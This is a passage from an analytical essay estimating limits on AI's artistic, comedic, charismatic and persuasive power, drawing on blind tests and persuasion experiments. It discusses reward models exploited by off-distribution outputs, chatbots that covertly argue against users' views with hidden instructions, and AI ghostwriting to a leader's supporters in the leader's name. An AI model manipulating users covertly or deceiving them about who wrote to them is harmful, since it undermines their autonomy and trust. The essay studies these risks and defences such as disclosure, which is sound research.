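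Berlyne's curve could explain the poetry results. Eliot's poems may be far too complex for a novice, while a plain ChatGPT poem may be close to the level of complexity a novice likes best. On this account, readers would come to prefer more complexity with experience, which would fit the finding that MFA writers rejected the ordinary AI excerpts that general readers liked.

Repetition changes how complex a work feels. A difficult song may improve over the first few hearings as listeners learn what comes next, while a simple one soon becomes boring. The same can happen to a whole style. Suppose each song in some style reduces the response to the next by 3 percent, and listeners never recover. Even an endless supply of equally good songs would then give them only as much pleasure as

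1 / 0.03 ≈ 33

songs heard fresh. Making every song twice as good would double the total, but so would inventing a second style that was equally good and quite unlike the first. In reality people do recover if they take a break, so the limit is looser than this, but an artist who can keep inventing has an advantage over one who can only polish.

Current models seem weak at exactly this. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research showing that writers who rely on AI produce a less diverse body of work between them. One commenter on *Problems with AI prose* noticed that the five human authors in the quiz all sounded different, while Claude's style barely changed. Similar drafts also make it less useful to write many of them. If the quality of any two drafts has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from choosing the best of n falls from σm(n) to

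√(1 − ρ) × σm(n).

If the quality of any two drafts has a correlation of 0.8, the best of 1,000 drafts is only 1.45 standard deviations above average, less than the 1.63 for the best of a dozen unrelated drafts.

The commenter blamed companies' training choices, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' results support this. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the excerpts by ordinary models as AI-written, but only 3 percent of those by models fine-tuned on an author's books. Training and running such a model cost a median of $81 per author. So this sameness is cheap to fix and not a ceiling, at least when the model has an author to imitate. Each fine-tuned model imitated an existing author's voice, and nobody has shown that AI can invent new voices that readers would want.

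### The same words under a different name

Altman predicted that people wouldn't care about a perfect poem by a machine. Researchers can measure this by keeping the text the same and changing only what they say about its author. The news site PsyPost describes 16 such experiments with 27,491 participants in total. In the first five, everyone read poems or stories by ChatGPT, but some believed a human had written them. Readers consistently gave lower ratings when they thought the author was a machine, whether the text was poetry or prose, and whether its characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. In Porter and Machery's experiment, telling people a poem was by AI lowered their ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had really written it.

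Whether the penalty for an AI label amounts to a ceiling depends on how it changes with quality. If readers rate AI-labelled texts half a point lower, a good enough text can make up for it. If they enjoy them 20 percent less, the penalty grows as the writing improves, and the ceiling for AI is 20 percent lower than for a human author of the same words. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing labels on weak and excellent texts.

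The penalty for an AI label varies by genre. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that readers became less absorbed in contemporary fiction when they believed an AI had written it, but the label made no difference for science fiction. Readers may care less about the author's own experience in science fiction, or an AI may seem like a suitable author for it. The penalty could also fade as people get used to AI authors.

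The penalty for AI authorship also disappears if readers aren't told about the AI. According to Il Foglio, the Villanova participants liked AI stories most when they believed a person had written them. An author who secretly used AI would benefit from the text without the penalty.

Read thinks that beliefs about authorship affect even blind tests. He thinks people use style to guess which text is human, then prefer that text because they want to prefer human writing. This would mean that Porter and Machery's readers liked ChatGPT's poems partly because they thought a human had written them. If Read is right, tastes should shift once people learn what AI writing looks like, and readers' standards would change whenever AI companies came close to meeting them. He points out that many social media users are already suspicious of dashes and certain turns of phrase.

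Chakrabarty and colleagues' data fit this theory only for experts. MFA writers liked an ordinary model's excerpt less the more confidently a program identified it as AI, but general readers showed no such pattern. A direct test would be to tell all readers that a machine wrote both texts. If readers still preferred the one AI actually wrote, guesses about authorship couldn't be the reason.

### Eggs too big to sit on

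Studies of animals give the best reason to expect AI art to provoke far stronger responses than any human artist has. In the middle of the twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that some animals prefer exaggerated imitations, which biologists call supernormal stimuli, to the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill to get food, but they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

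Supernormal stimuli work because evolution shaped each response only over the range of things that animals encountered. If larger eggs were usually healthier, a bird that preferred the largest egg in its nest did well, and no natural egg was big enough for the preference to cause trouble. A reward model goes wrong in much the same way when a system finds outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Stimuli stronger than the best natural examples may therefore be possible, and a machine that could search widely enough might find sights, sounds or stories that affect people more than any they have known.

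People respond to exaggeration, such as sweets that are sweeter than fruit and cartoon eyes that are larger than any real ones. The comparison with gull chicks seems most convincing for simple cues that nearly everyone responds to, such as those in faces. People's tastes agree far more on faces than on abstract paintings. The comparison is weaker for a novel, whose effect depends on thousands of words in order and on what the reader knows and remembers. People also get bored, warn one another and come to look down on some pleasures, whereas gull chicks have little chance to learn from one another.

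Human artists have been exaggerating for thousands of years too, so they have probably found many of the easy cues already. Supernormal stimuli also have limits, since a gull chick would not respond to a rod ten metres long. They show that a ceiling can be well above the best natural example, but not how far it is above the best human art. The blind tests can't settle this either, because participants only choose which of two works they prefer or rate one on a short scale. Researchers could learn more by measuring how often people cry, get chills or stay up all night to finish a book, and checking whether any AI work exceeds the highest rate for a human work.

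### Liking, esteem and lasting influence

Audiences' liking for a work, critics' admiration and influence on later artists do not always go together. Liking is the easiest of the three for AI to optimise, because people can report it within minutes and developers can train on millions of their choices. Berlyne's curve and boredom also apply most directly to liking.

Esteem among experts is harder to win but may be a clearer target. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which excerpt was better written, the MFA writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, so a single text could please most of them. But experts also value originality, so a new novel that matched *Wolf Hall* in every sentence would earn less admiration than Mantel's did. Even with flawless prose, an AI that only imitates authors would therefore have a lower ceiling on esteem than on liking.

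Lasting influence is partly competitive, because schools can teach only so many books and people can remember only so many songs. If AI doubled the number of great works, the average great work would have less influence. This may affect new human authors first. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote an American judge, Vince Chhabria, who speculated that AI books would hardly hurt established authors such as Agatha Christie but might keep the next Christie from getting noticed. They think established authors are at risk too, because readers liked the imitations of distinctive voices so much.

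Artistic influence also takes decades to measure, and it depends on luck, as the Music Lab worlds showed on a small scale. An early sign would be human writers or musicians deliberately copying a style that originated in AI work. That would be better evidence of influence than another blind test, because artists who copy a style have usually decided it offers them something they couldn't find elsewhere.

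## Humour and charisma

Humour is easy to measure because a comedian knows within seconds whether a joke has worked, whereas an artist's influence can take decades to show. But humour may be harder to improve than prose, because a joke depends on surprise, timing and what the audience already knows, and quickly stops being funny when repeated.

Suppose a punchline lies at a distance d from what the audience expects. People who get the joke enjoy it in proportion to d, but the share who get it falls as e^(−d/k), where k measures how much context the comedian and the audience have in common. The average amusement is then

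d × e^(−d/k),

which peaks at d = k with a value of about 0.37k. A skilled comedian can find the best distance, but only a larger k raises the peak. Two old friends who share twice as much context can reach twice the height, which may be why private jokes work so well between people who aren't otherwise funny.

In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players improvise funny answers to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) reports that people's funniness ratings were most closely tied to an answer's empathy, or how well it connected with feelings and situations they shared. Language models wrote relevant, coherent answers but fell short on empathy.

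Repetition limits jokes more than music. If each hearing of a joke is half as amusing as the last, the total amusement never exceeds twice that of the first hearing, however often the joke is repeated. In the earlier example, where each song in a musical style dulled the next by 3 percent, the limit was about 33 times the enjoyment of the first song.

Delivery matters too. Yaelle Zribi and colleagues studied 90 filmed stand-up specials in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* (Miller, Amir and colleagues, 2026). Comedians got more laughs on topics where they moved less (a correlation of −0.75 across 24 topics), perhaps because they stand still before a punchline. The topics themselves could explain some of this, since personal stories got more laughs than geopolitics.

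### AI jokes against human jokes

The largest collection of humour ratings comes from the New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain et al., 2024) presents more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions. Even the best captions had low average ratings, so the scale's maximum didn't limit their scores. The paper also compares captions by Claude 3 Opus with captions from the human top ten, which is a harsh test. The data cover eight years of weekly contests, or about 5,500 captions per contest. If quality follows a normal distribution, the ten best of 5,500 are on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

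In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with members of the public and with professional comedy writers. The model and 105 members of the public completed the same comic prompts, such as naming a lesser-known room in the White House. The model also wrote headlines in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The professional writers' headlines scored 0.12 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

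*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025) compared GPT-4o with online participants at captioning popular images. In a separate experiment, a writer for a late-night television show and Witscript, a joke-writing program built on a GPT model, each wrote punchlines for the same eight topics. A comedian who didn't know which punchlines were AI-written performed them to audiences of 35 and 15 at a comedy club in North Hollywood, and the researchers measured the laughter. For the workshop on computational humour, Jens Lemmens and colleagues compared GPT-4o's insults with those from Comedy Central's celebrity roasts.

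| AI | Human side | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Members of the public | Members of the public | AI 2.63, humans 2.20 out of 6 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Professional writers at *The Onion* | Students | AI 2.37, humans 2.49 out of 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Leading entries in a public contest | Crowd workers | 35.4% preferred AI |
| Claude 3 Opus | Leading entries in a public contest | One expert | 1.6% preferred AI |
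| GPT-4o | Members of the public | Members of the public | AI funnier on average |
| Witscript | Professional television writer | Comedy club audiences | No clear difference |
| GPT-4o | Televised professional roasts | Survey participants | No clear difference |

By these results, AI was funnier than typical people some years ago and close to working professionals in short written jokes. The comedy club result depended partly on a professional comedy writer, who picked Witscript's best joke on each topic. The human writer also submitted only his or her best, but Witscript needed a person to recognise what was funny. Eight jokes a night is also far too few to detect anything but a huge difference.

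Average ratings can hide what happens among the best jokes. GPT-4o's memes were funnier on average than the participants' memes, yet people had made most of the four funniest. That could happen if human jokes vary more. Suppose AI memes average 0.3 standard deviations funnier, but their quality varies 20 percent less. The best of n human memes then catches up when

m(n) = 0.3 + 0.8 × m(n),

or m(n) = 1.5, which takes about ten memes. With larger batches, the best human meme pulls ahead. Four memes are weak evidence for this explanation, but comedy rewards the best jokes much more than the average ones, since comedians throw most of their material away.

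### Judges who barely agree

Newer results come mostly from contests between AI systems. In *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), 37 teams built programs to write jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. The jokes had to use rare pairs of words or recent headlines, to prevent models from repeating old jokes. People voted between pairs of jokes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given simple instructions, tied for first place in every part of the contest, and most of the elaborate systems could not clearly beat it.

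Model size doesn't seem to help much either. At the computational humour workshop, Jatin Agrawal and Radhika Mamidi compared five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, on 50 themes. An AI judge ranked the models exactly by size, but human judges found no significant difference overall.

These results could mean that jokes are near a ceiling, but they could also reflect disagreement among judges about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and agreement among them was only 31.7 percent. If this is the share of pairs on which all three made the same choice, and ties weren't allowed, then flipping coins would have produced 25 percent. Any two of the judges would have agreed about 54 percent of the time on average, whereas the MFA writers who judged literary excerpts agreed in about 84 percent of pairs.

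Under the formula for random verdicts, two judges would agree 54 percent of the time if about 70 percent of verdicts were coin flips and the rest always favoured the better joke. A perfect comedian would then win only 65 percent of comparisons, an Elo lead of about 108 points. This isn't a fixed limit, since judges would probably agree more if one joke were far better, but a real improvement could easily look like a tie. Agrawal and Mamidi's results fit this explanation. On themes where the human judges agreed with each other, they significantly preferred the largest model, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.039).

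Disagreement also makes it difficult to train a model to recognise good jokes. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,947 rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, matched the player's choice 13 to 18 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. Always picking the card most popular with players in general, without reading the sentence, would have matched the player's choice 19 percent of the time.

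A perfect score was never possible, because different players would choose different cards from the same hand. If the most popular card in a typical hand would get 25 percent of the votes, a judge who knew nothing about the player could match no more than 25 percent of choices. The data record only one player's choice for each hand, so the true limit is unknown. But the models agreed with one another in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, much more than they agreed with people. Four of the five models chose jokes about the body in 31 to 40 percent of rounds, compared with 21 percent for humans. A developer who used one model to judge another's jokes might therefore get jokes that mainly language models rate highly.

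Results are more promising on the narrower task of choosing between jokes. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) describes a model trained to pick the funnier of two New Yorker captions. It did almost as well as Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the founder of its caption contest. Five experts on the contest agreed strongly with one another, though they were comparing captions that the public had ranked far apart, such as the first and the thousandth. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a top-ranked system in the joke-writing contest. It treats funniness as dependent on the audience and attributes most of the system's success to choosing well among candidate jokes. Better selection may therefore be the most promising way to make AI funnier, especially if it takes the intended audience into account.

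None of these contests puts the latest models against the best living comedians, so humour has no equivalent of the experiments with debating champions. A fair contest would take place on stage. Gorenz and Schwarz note that people usually find jokes less funny as plain text than in other formats, and they cite an experiment in which the same written jokes seemed funnier when readers believed they came from the comedian Chris Rock. That difference comes from how the audience sees the comedian, so better writing can't produce it.

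### Charisma as a set of techniques

Charisma is influence that comes from the person rather than the argument. John Antonakis, a psychologist at the University of Lausanne, and his colleagues have broken part of it down into techniques that people can learn. Charismatic speakers use metaphors, stories, contrasts and rhetorical questions. They express moral conviction, put the group's feelings into words, and set ambitious goals while sounding confident that the group can reach them. They also use an animated voice, facial expressions and gestures.

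Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues tested these techniques on temporary workers hired to prepare envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign. They randomly assigned the workers to hear a standard speech, a speech with many more charismatic elements, or the standard speech with extra pay for extra output. *Experiments on Charisma* describes the materials they used. *Just Words?* (2021), their published account, reports that the charismatic speech raised output by about 17 percent, roughly as much as performance pay did.

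That is a large effect for a short speech, and it was measured in work rather than survey answers. But the workers had already agreed to do the job, and most people approve of hospitals, so the speech only had to make them work harder, without changing their minds about anything. The similar effect of performance pay might also mean that both groups were nearing the maximum speed at which people can prepare envelopes. A fourth group given both the speech and the extra pay would have helped test this.

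In related laboratory experiments, people heard a speech and then played a game in which they could keep money or put it into a common fund that benefited everyone. Charismatic speeches raised contributions by up to 19 percent, but the effect varied with the social setting.

*Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* describes an attempt to repeat the envelope result with videos instead of live speeches. In its first study, with 118 participants, rewards improved performance but charisma did not. If half of the participants saw the charismatic speech, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Charisma may also have much less effect on video than in person.

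Text may weaken charisma further. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the humans did no better with stories, shared values and careful listening than with facts. These approaches overlap with the charismatic techniques, but the persuaders could use them only in a chat window. They were also trying to change a stranger's view of a policy, which isn't much like inspiring a willing worker. If charisma were only a matter of wording, AI would already have most of it, since any current language model can fill a speech with metaphors and rhetorical questions.

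### The person or the moment

Historical leaders are the main evidence that charisma's effects can far exceed a 17 percent gain in output. Sceptics reply that circumstances explain much of these leaders' influence. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, was famous for a "reality distortion field" that made people believe in his plans, but it had little effect outside selling computers and phones. Personality cults depend on putting the leader's face on every street corner, which takes an organisation. The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected advances in behavioural science to make Hitler's degree of control over populations common, but they didn't.

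The point about posters is weaker than it looks, because Hitler and Muhammad, Scott Alexander's two examples, had to win over the people who would later spread their message.

A simple model shows how much it matters whether a leader's success came from the person or from the circumstances. Suppose a would-be leader's influence is the sum of personal charisma and favourable circumstances, both normally distributed and independent, and that charisma accounts for a share s of the variance. The most influential of n would-be leaders will then have, on average, personal charisma

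√s × m(n)

standard deviations above the mean. For a million would-be leaders, m(n) is about 4.9. If charisma accounts for half of the variance, the most influential leader is about 3.5 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 3,700 reaches. If it accounts for only a tenth, the figure is about 1.5, and 6 percent of people are at least as charismatic.

In the second case, an AI that copied a dictator's manner would gain little, because thousands of unsuccessful politicians had the same manner. But the model doesn't imply a low ceiling on charisma. If circumstances decide who becomes famous, the most charismatic people in history were probably unknown, so we have never seen what they could have done with a large audience.

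Circumstances could also favour AI even if its charisma is ordinary. A human leader appeals to one country at one point in its history, whereas a chatbot talks to millions of people, some of whom are already receptive because they are lonely, newly bereaved or looking for a cause.

### Warmth, attachment and obedience

People often rate AI as expressing more empathy than humans do. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht had 556 people compare written replies by AI and humans to descriptions of personal experiences. The participants preferred the AI replies and found them more compassionate, even when trained crisis responders had written the human replies and they knew which replies were by AI. Participants in the 2026 fundraising experiment also rated Claude as more empathetic than professional canvassers.

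People still value a reply more when they believe that a person is listening. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues gave 6,282 people AI-written replies to emotional situations from their own lives. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a human. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than understanding. Better writing can make a reply show more understanding, but it can't make a reader believe that a machine has felt the same grief.

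People have still become attached to chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its ChatGPT app. Many users protested, some describing the change as losing a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from the app for good, it said 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be a few hundred thousand people. It is hard to tell how many of them were attached to the model and how many just liked its writing.

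People can be attached to a chatbot without doing what it says, just as they can love a grandparent or a radio presenter without taking their advice on pensions. Attachment led GPT-4o's users to complain, and some to pay, but they did so to keep something they enjoyed, whereas charismatic leaders get followers to give up things they enjoy for someone else's goal.

Researchers could measure that power by randomly assigning people to a warm chatbot or an equally helpful but impersonal one for several months. Both chatbots would then make the same demanding request, such as volunteering for a weekend, and the difference in how many people agreed would show the effect of the warmth. Ratings of empathy can't replace this test, because in the experiments with expert persuaders, slowing the AI down made it much less persuasive but only slightly reduced people's sense that it understood them.

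### Scarce attention and endless patience

An AI lacks some of what makes people follow a leader, such as the ability to share their risks. Suppose people give a new leader a 30 percent chance of being sincere, and 60 percent of sincere leaders would march at the front of a dangerous protest, compared with 10 percent of frauds. Seeing the leader march multiplies the odds of sincerity by six, which raises the chance to 72 percent. An AI has no body to put in danger, so it could call for the same march without risking anything, whether or not it was sincere, and a sensible listener would learn almost nothing about its sincerity from the call.

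Status is another source of charisma. Followers of a rising politician may get jobs, introductions or the respect of other followers. A person can also make others feel guilty for letting them down. Someone may send flowers on Mother's Day because their mother would be sad otherwise, but few people would feel as bad about disappointing a chatbot. The failed video replication suggests that bodily presence matters too, though voice and video may let AI imitate some of it.

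An AI can give each person far more time than a human leader can. A leader who spent 16 hours a day giving supporters ten minutes each could speak to 96 of them. A chatbot can talk to every supporter for an hour a day without losing patience, and remember what each of them said about their children last spring. Memory should help with humour too, because shared experiences provide material for private jokes.

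But people may value attention less when it is plentiful. They treasure ten minutes with a famous leader partly because the leader could have spent that time with somebody else. A chatbot gives up nothing to listen, and its users know it listens to everyone. Rubin and colleagues found that people looking for emotional engagement consistently chose a human over an AI, even though the AI could have answered at once.

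An AI could get around much of this by working for a human leader. The leader would supply the status, the body and the personal risk, while the AI wrote the speeches and corresponded privately with every supporter in the leader's name. Supporters who believed the leader wrote the letters would value the attention as if it were scarce. The partnership could have a much higher ceiling than either would have alone, but no published experiment has tested this.

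## Forgetting, attention and resistance outside experiments

A politician's AI could write to every supporter, but it would influence only the people who read the letters, and only for as long as the effect lasted. The total influence of a message is roughly

people reached × share who engage × average effect on those who engage × retention,

where retention is the share of the immediate effect still present at some later date. Nearly everyone in a persuasion experiment engages, because the researchers pay them to, and most experiments measure the effect within minutes. They therefore tell us about the average effect and very little about the other three factors.

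Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that got replies from 1.7 percent of the voters its chatbots texted. Only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Suppose a campaign with the same reply rate texts a million voters, its chatbot wins over 20 of every 100 who reply, and 40 percent of that effect survives a month. The campaign has then gained 1,360 supporters, or 0.14 percent of the people it texted. Even if the chatbot won over everyone who replied and nobody forgot its arguments, this campaign could gain no more than 17,000 supporters, or 1.7 percent of the people it texted.

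### The price of attention

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the combined cost of both steps. In their first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. In their second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. But campaigns could buy more advertising much more easily than find more voters willing to chat.

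Newer models are more persuasive. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations with AI had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video. If starting a conversation costs as much as before, that would cut the price to about $32 to $50 per voter, a useful but modest saving for campaigns.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. The results on AI fit this pattern. AI had about 1.7 times the effect of elite debaters, whereas raising a reply rate from 1.7 to 17 percent would multiply a campaign's influence by ten. Attention also has a ceiling, since no more than 100 percent of people can engage, but campaigns are so far below it that they probably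 have much more to gain from attracting attention than from improving their arguments.

Persuasiveness can increase reach, because people pass on things that moved them. AI may also become better at starting conversations. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can use identity checks to keep AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade, and that these checks will probably become stricter. The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't need to start conversations or get past these checks, because users bring the chatbot questions every day.

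### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot could change people's opinions without telling them it was trying to. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

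Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

The open conversation was far more powerful, but people can decline it. If a share f of a population takes part and nobody else changes their mind, the average effect across the population is 21f points. This equals the covert effect when

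f = 1/21 ≈ 4.8 percent.

When the effects are measured in standard deviations, the break-even share is 0.034/0.36, or about 9 percent. Rounding explains part of the difference, since a covert effect of 1.4 points would also round to 1.

Participation in the real world seems to be lower than either figure. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9 percent) were willing to talk politics with an AI. At that rate, open conversations would move the whole population by 0.2 points. At the midterm campaign's reply rate, they would move it by only 0.4 points, even if everyone who replied had a full conversation. A chatbot that people already use could therefore influence a population more by arguing covertly than a campaign could by inviting everyone to a debate, even though covert argument persuades each person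 much less.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason to discount the 21 points. The 1-point estimate of the covert effect is imprecise. If the three groups were equal, with about 1,050 people each, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be √(2/1,050), or 0.044 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes might halve it, but even then the true covert effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

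The average also doesn't show how strong each covert argument was. Somebody who used the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never have mentioned the policy. If only one user in ten raised it, an average effect of 0.034 would mean 0.34 among those users, nearly as much as in the open conversation. Covert argument would then work well when the subject came up, and a company could increase the average effect a lot by steering conversations towards it, though users would be more likely to notice. If most users discussed the policy many times, covert argument is weak, and the ceiling on covert persuasion is much lower than in the first case.

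A shift of 1 point also matters more for a large audience. Among 100 million users, it would change a million people's answers.

### What is left months later

The effect of a conversation with AI usually fades considerably within weeks. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the immigration experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 57 percent of Claude's effect and 56 percent of the effect of the teacher's video remained after five weeks. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump, and that a weaker effect was still evident a month later.

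Beliefs in conspiracy theories seem to be an exception, since the reductions that Costello, Pennycook and Rand achieved with GPT-4 Turbo did not fade over two months. This may be because voters constantly hear the other side's case on immigration from the news and friends, while few people around a former believer will argue that the moon landings were fake.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debating champions and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked all participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did, a median of ten months after their conversation.

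| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | 95 percent interval at follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 pp | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 pp | 5% |

AI's lead over humans shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The effect on donations disappeared sooner. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children, but by then neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

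Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but they analysed it with the same statistical models they had used earlier. They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain if people were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. They had also considered that AI's long, rapid messages might leave people less time to think of objections, in which case AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. It did not, but the comparison is imprecise, because the intervals for both AI and human persuaders include retention as high as 26 percent of the initial effect.

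How much this forgetting matters depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that talks to voters the day before an election loses almost none of its effect. Someone who wants to change what a country believes would have to keep talking to people.

### When conversations repeat

Suppose a chatbot has one persuasive conversation a month with each user. If every conversation adds the same effect E, and a share r of each effect survives from one month to the next, the total just after the latest conversation approaches

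E(1 + r + r² + …) = E / (1 − r).

With 40 percent monthly retention, the total levels off at 1.67 times the first effect, or about 21 pp if the first effect is 12.9 pp. But if effects fade at a constant rate that leaves 14 percent after ten months, monthly retention is 0.14^(1/10), or 82 percent, and the total approaches 5.6 times the first effect. That would be 72 pp, which is impossible because an audience that starts at 50 on a scale that ends at 100 can gain at most 50. The model therefore predicts either a moderate gain or one too large for the scale, depending on which measurement of forgetting it uses. Given the sampling error in the ten-month figure alone, the 5.6 multiplier could be anywhere from 3.4 to 7.8.

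No constant rate of forgetting fits both measurements. A rate that left 40 percent of the effect after one month would leave only 0.01 percent after ten, while a rate slow enough to fit the ten-month result would leave 82 percent after one. The two measurements come from different models and participants, but they suggest that people forget quickly at first and then slowly. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with the same pattern, where effects halved within ten days and then held steady for up to a month.

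Suppose 40 percent of an effect survives the first month and the remainder then shrinks by 11 percent a month, which fits both figures. The total would approach

1 + 0.4/0.11 ≈ 4.6

times the first effect. Most of it would come from what was left of old conversations, so the slow later stage of forgetting matters most, and it is also the hardest stage to measure. If even a small remainder never faded, only the end of the scale would stop the total from growing.

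The assumption that every conversation adds the same amount is doubtful, because the chatbot would soon run out of new arguments. It must also fail near the end of the scale. Suppose instead that each conversation moves people a constant share k of the distance still available. If G is the distance available at the start, the total just after a conversation levels off at

kG / (1 − r(1 − k)).

For an audience that starts at 50, G = 50, and a first effect of 12.9 pp gives k ≈ 0.26. The total then levels off at about 18 pp with 40 percent monthly retention and 33 pp with 82 percent. This range is still wide, but both figures exceed the best result from any single conversation in these experiments.

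Experiments suggest that the effects of repeated exposure to news add up modestly. Baum and colleagues describe one in which a second partisan article moved attitudes further, but by less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. Their own first experiment, in November 2017, began with 7,393 Americans. Participants read an article for or against legalising marijuana, or one about grocery shopping, and a week later many of them read another. The effects of a single article could last a week. Two further experiments, on breaking up large technology companies, tested whether the effects of articles and video also lasted. But Baum and colleagues concluded that testing whether the effects add up would take an unrealistic number of participants.

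That obstacle comes largely from the weakness of a single article. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, an experiment needs about

2 × (2.8/d)²

people in each group. If one article moves attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations and a second adds half as much, d is 0.05 and each group needs about 6,300 people. An open conversation with AI moved attitudes by 0.36 in the eight-week experiment. If a second conversation added half as much, about 480 people per group would be enough. Researchers could therefore test accumulation with chatbots even though they couldn't with news articles, and Hackenburg and colleagues recommend doing so.

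### Disclosure, warnings and rival arguments

People may also learn to resist persuasion. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this helps people resist. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The study varied only what participants learned about the chatbot beforehand.

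Attitudes moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The label did not reduce the shift, even though 97.8 percent of those who saw it remembered it. It probably added no new information, since at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

A third version of the disclosure also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported harsher penalties for the campaign.

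*Just the Facts (2026)* found less resistance. When an AI argued against conspiracy theories, telling people that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimated loss from the warning was 1.8 points, though it could have been as large as 6. The two studies differed in both their subjects and their disclosures. Learning that someone will try to persuade you is much less alarming than learning that they have orders to hide it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of their disclosure mattered, and they note that its effect may wear off as people get used to such notices. A dishonest campaign could also lie about its chatbot's purpose.

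Other defences try to prepare people in advance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* reports some protection from brief teaching about AI. But warnings don't always work, as Carrella and colleagues found with tailored advertisements.

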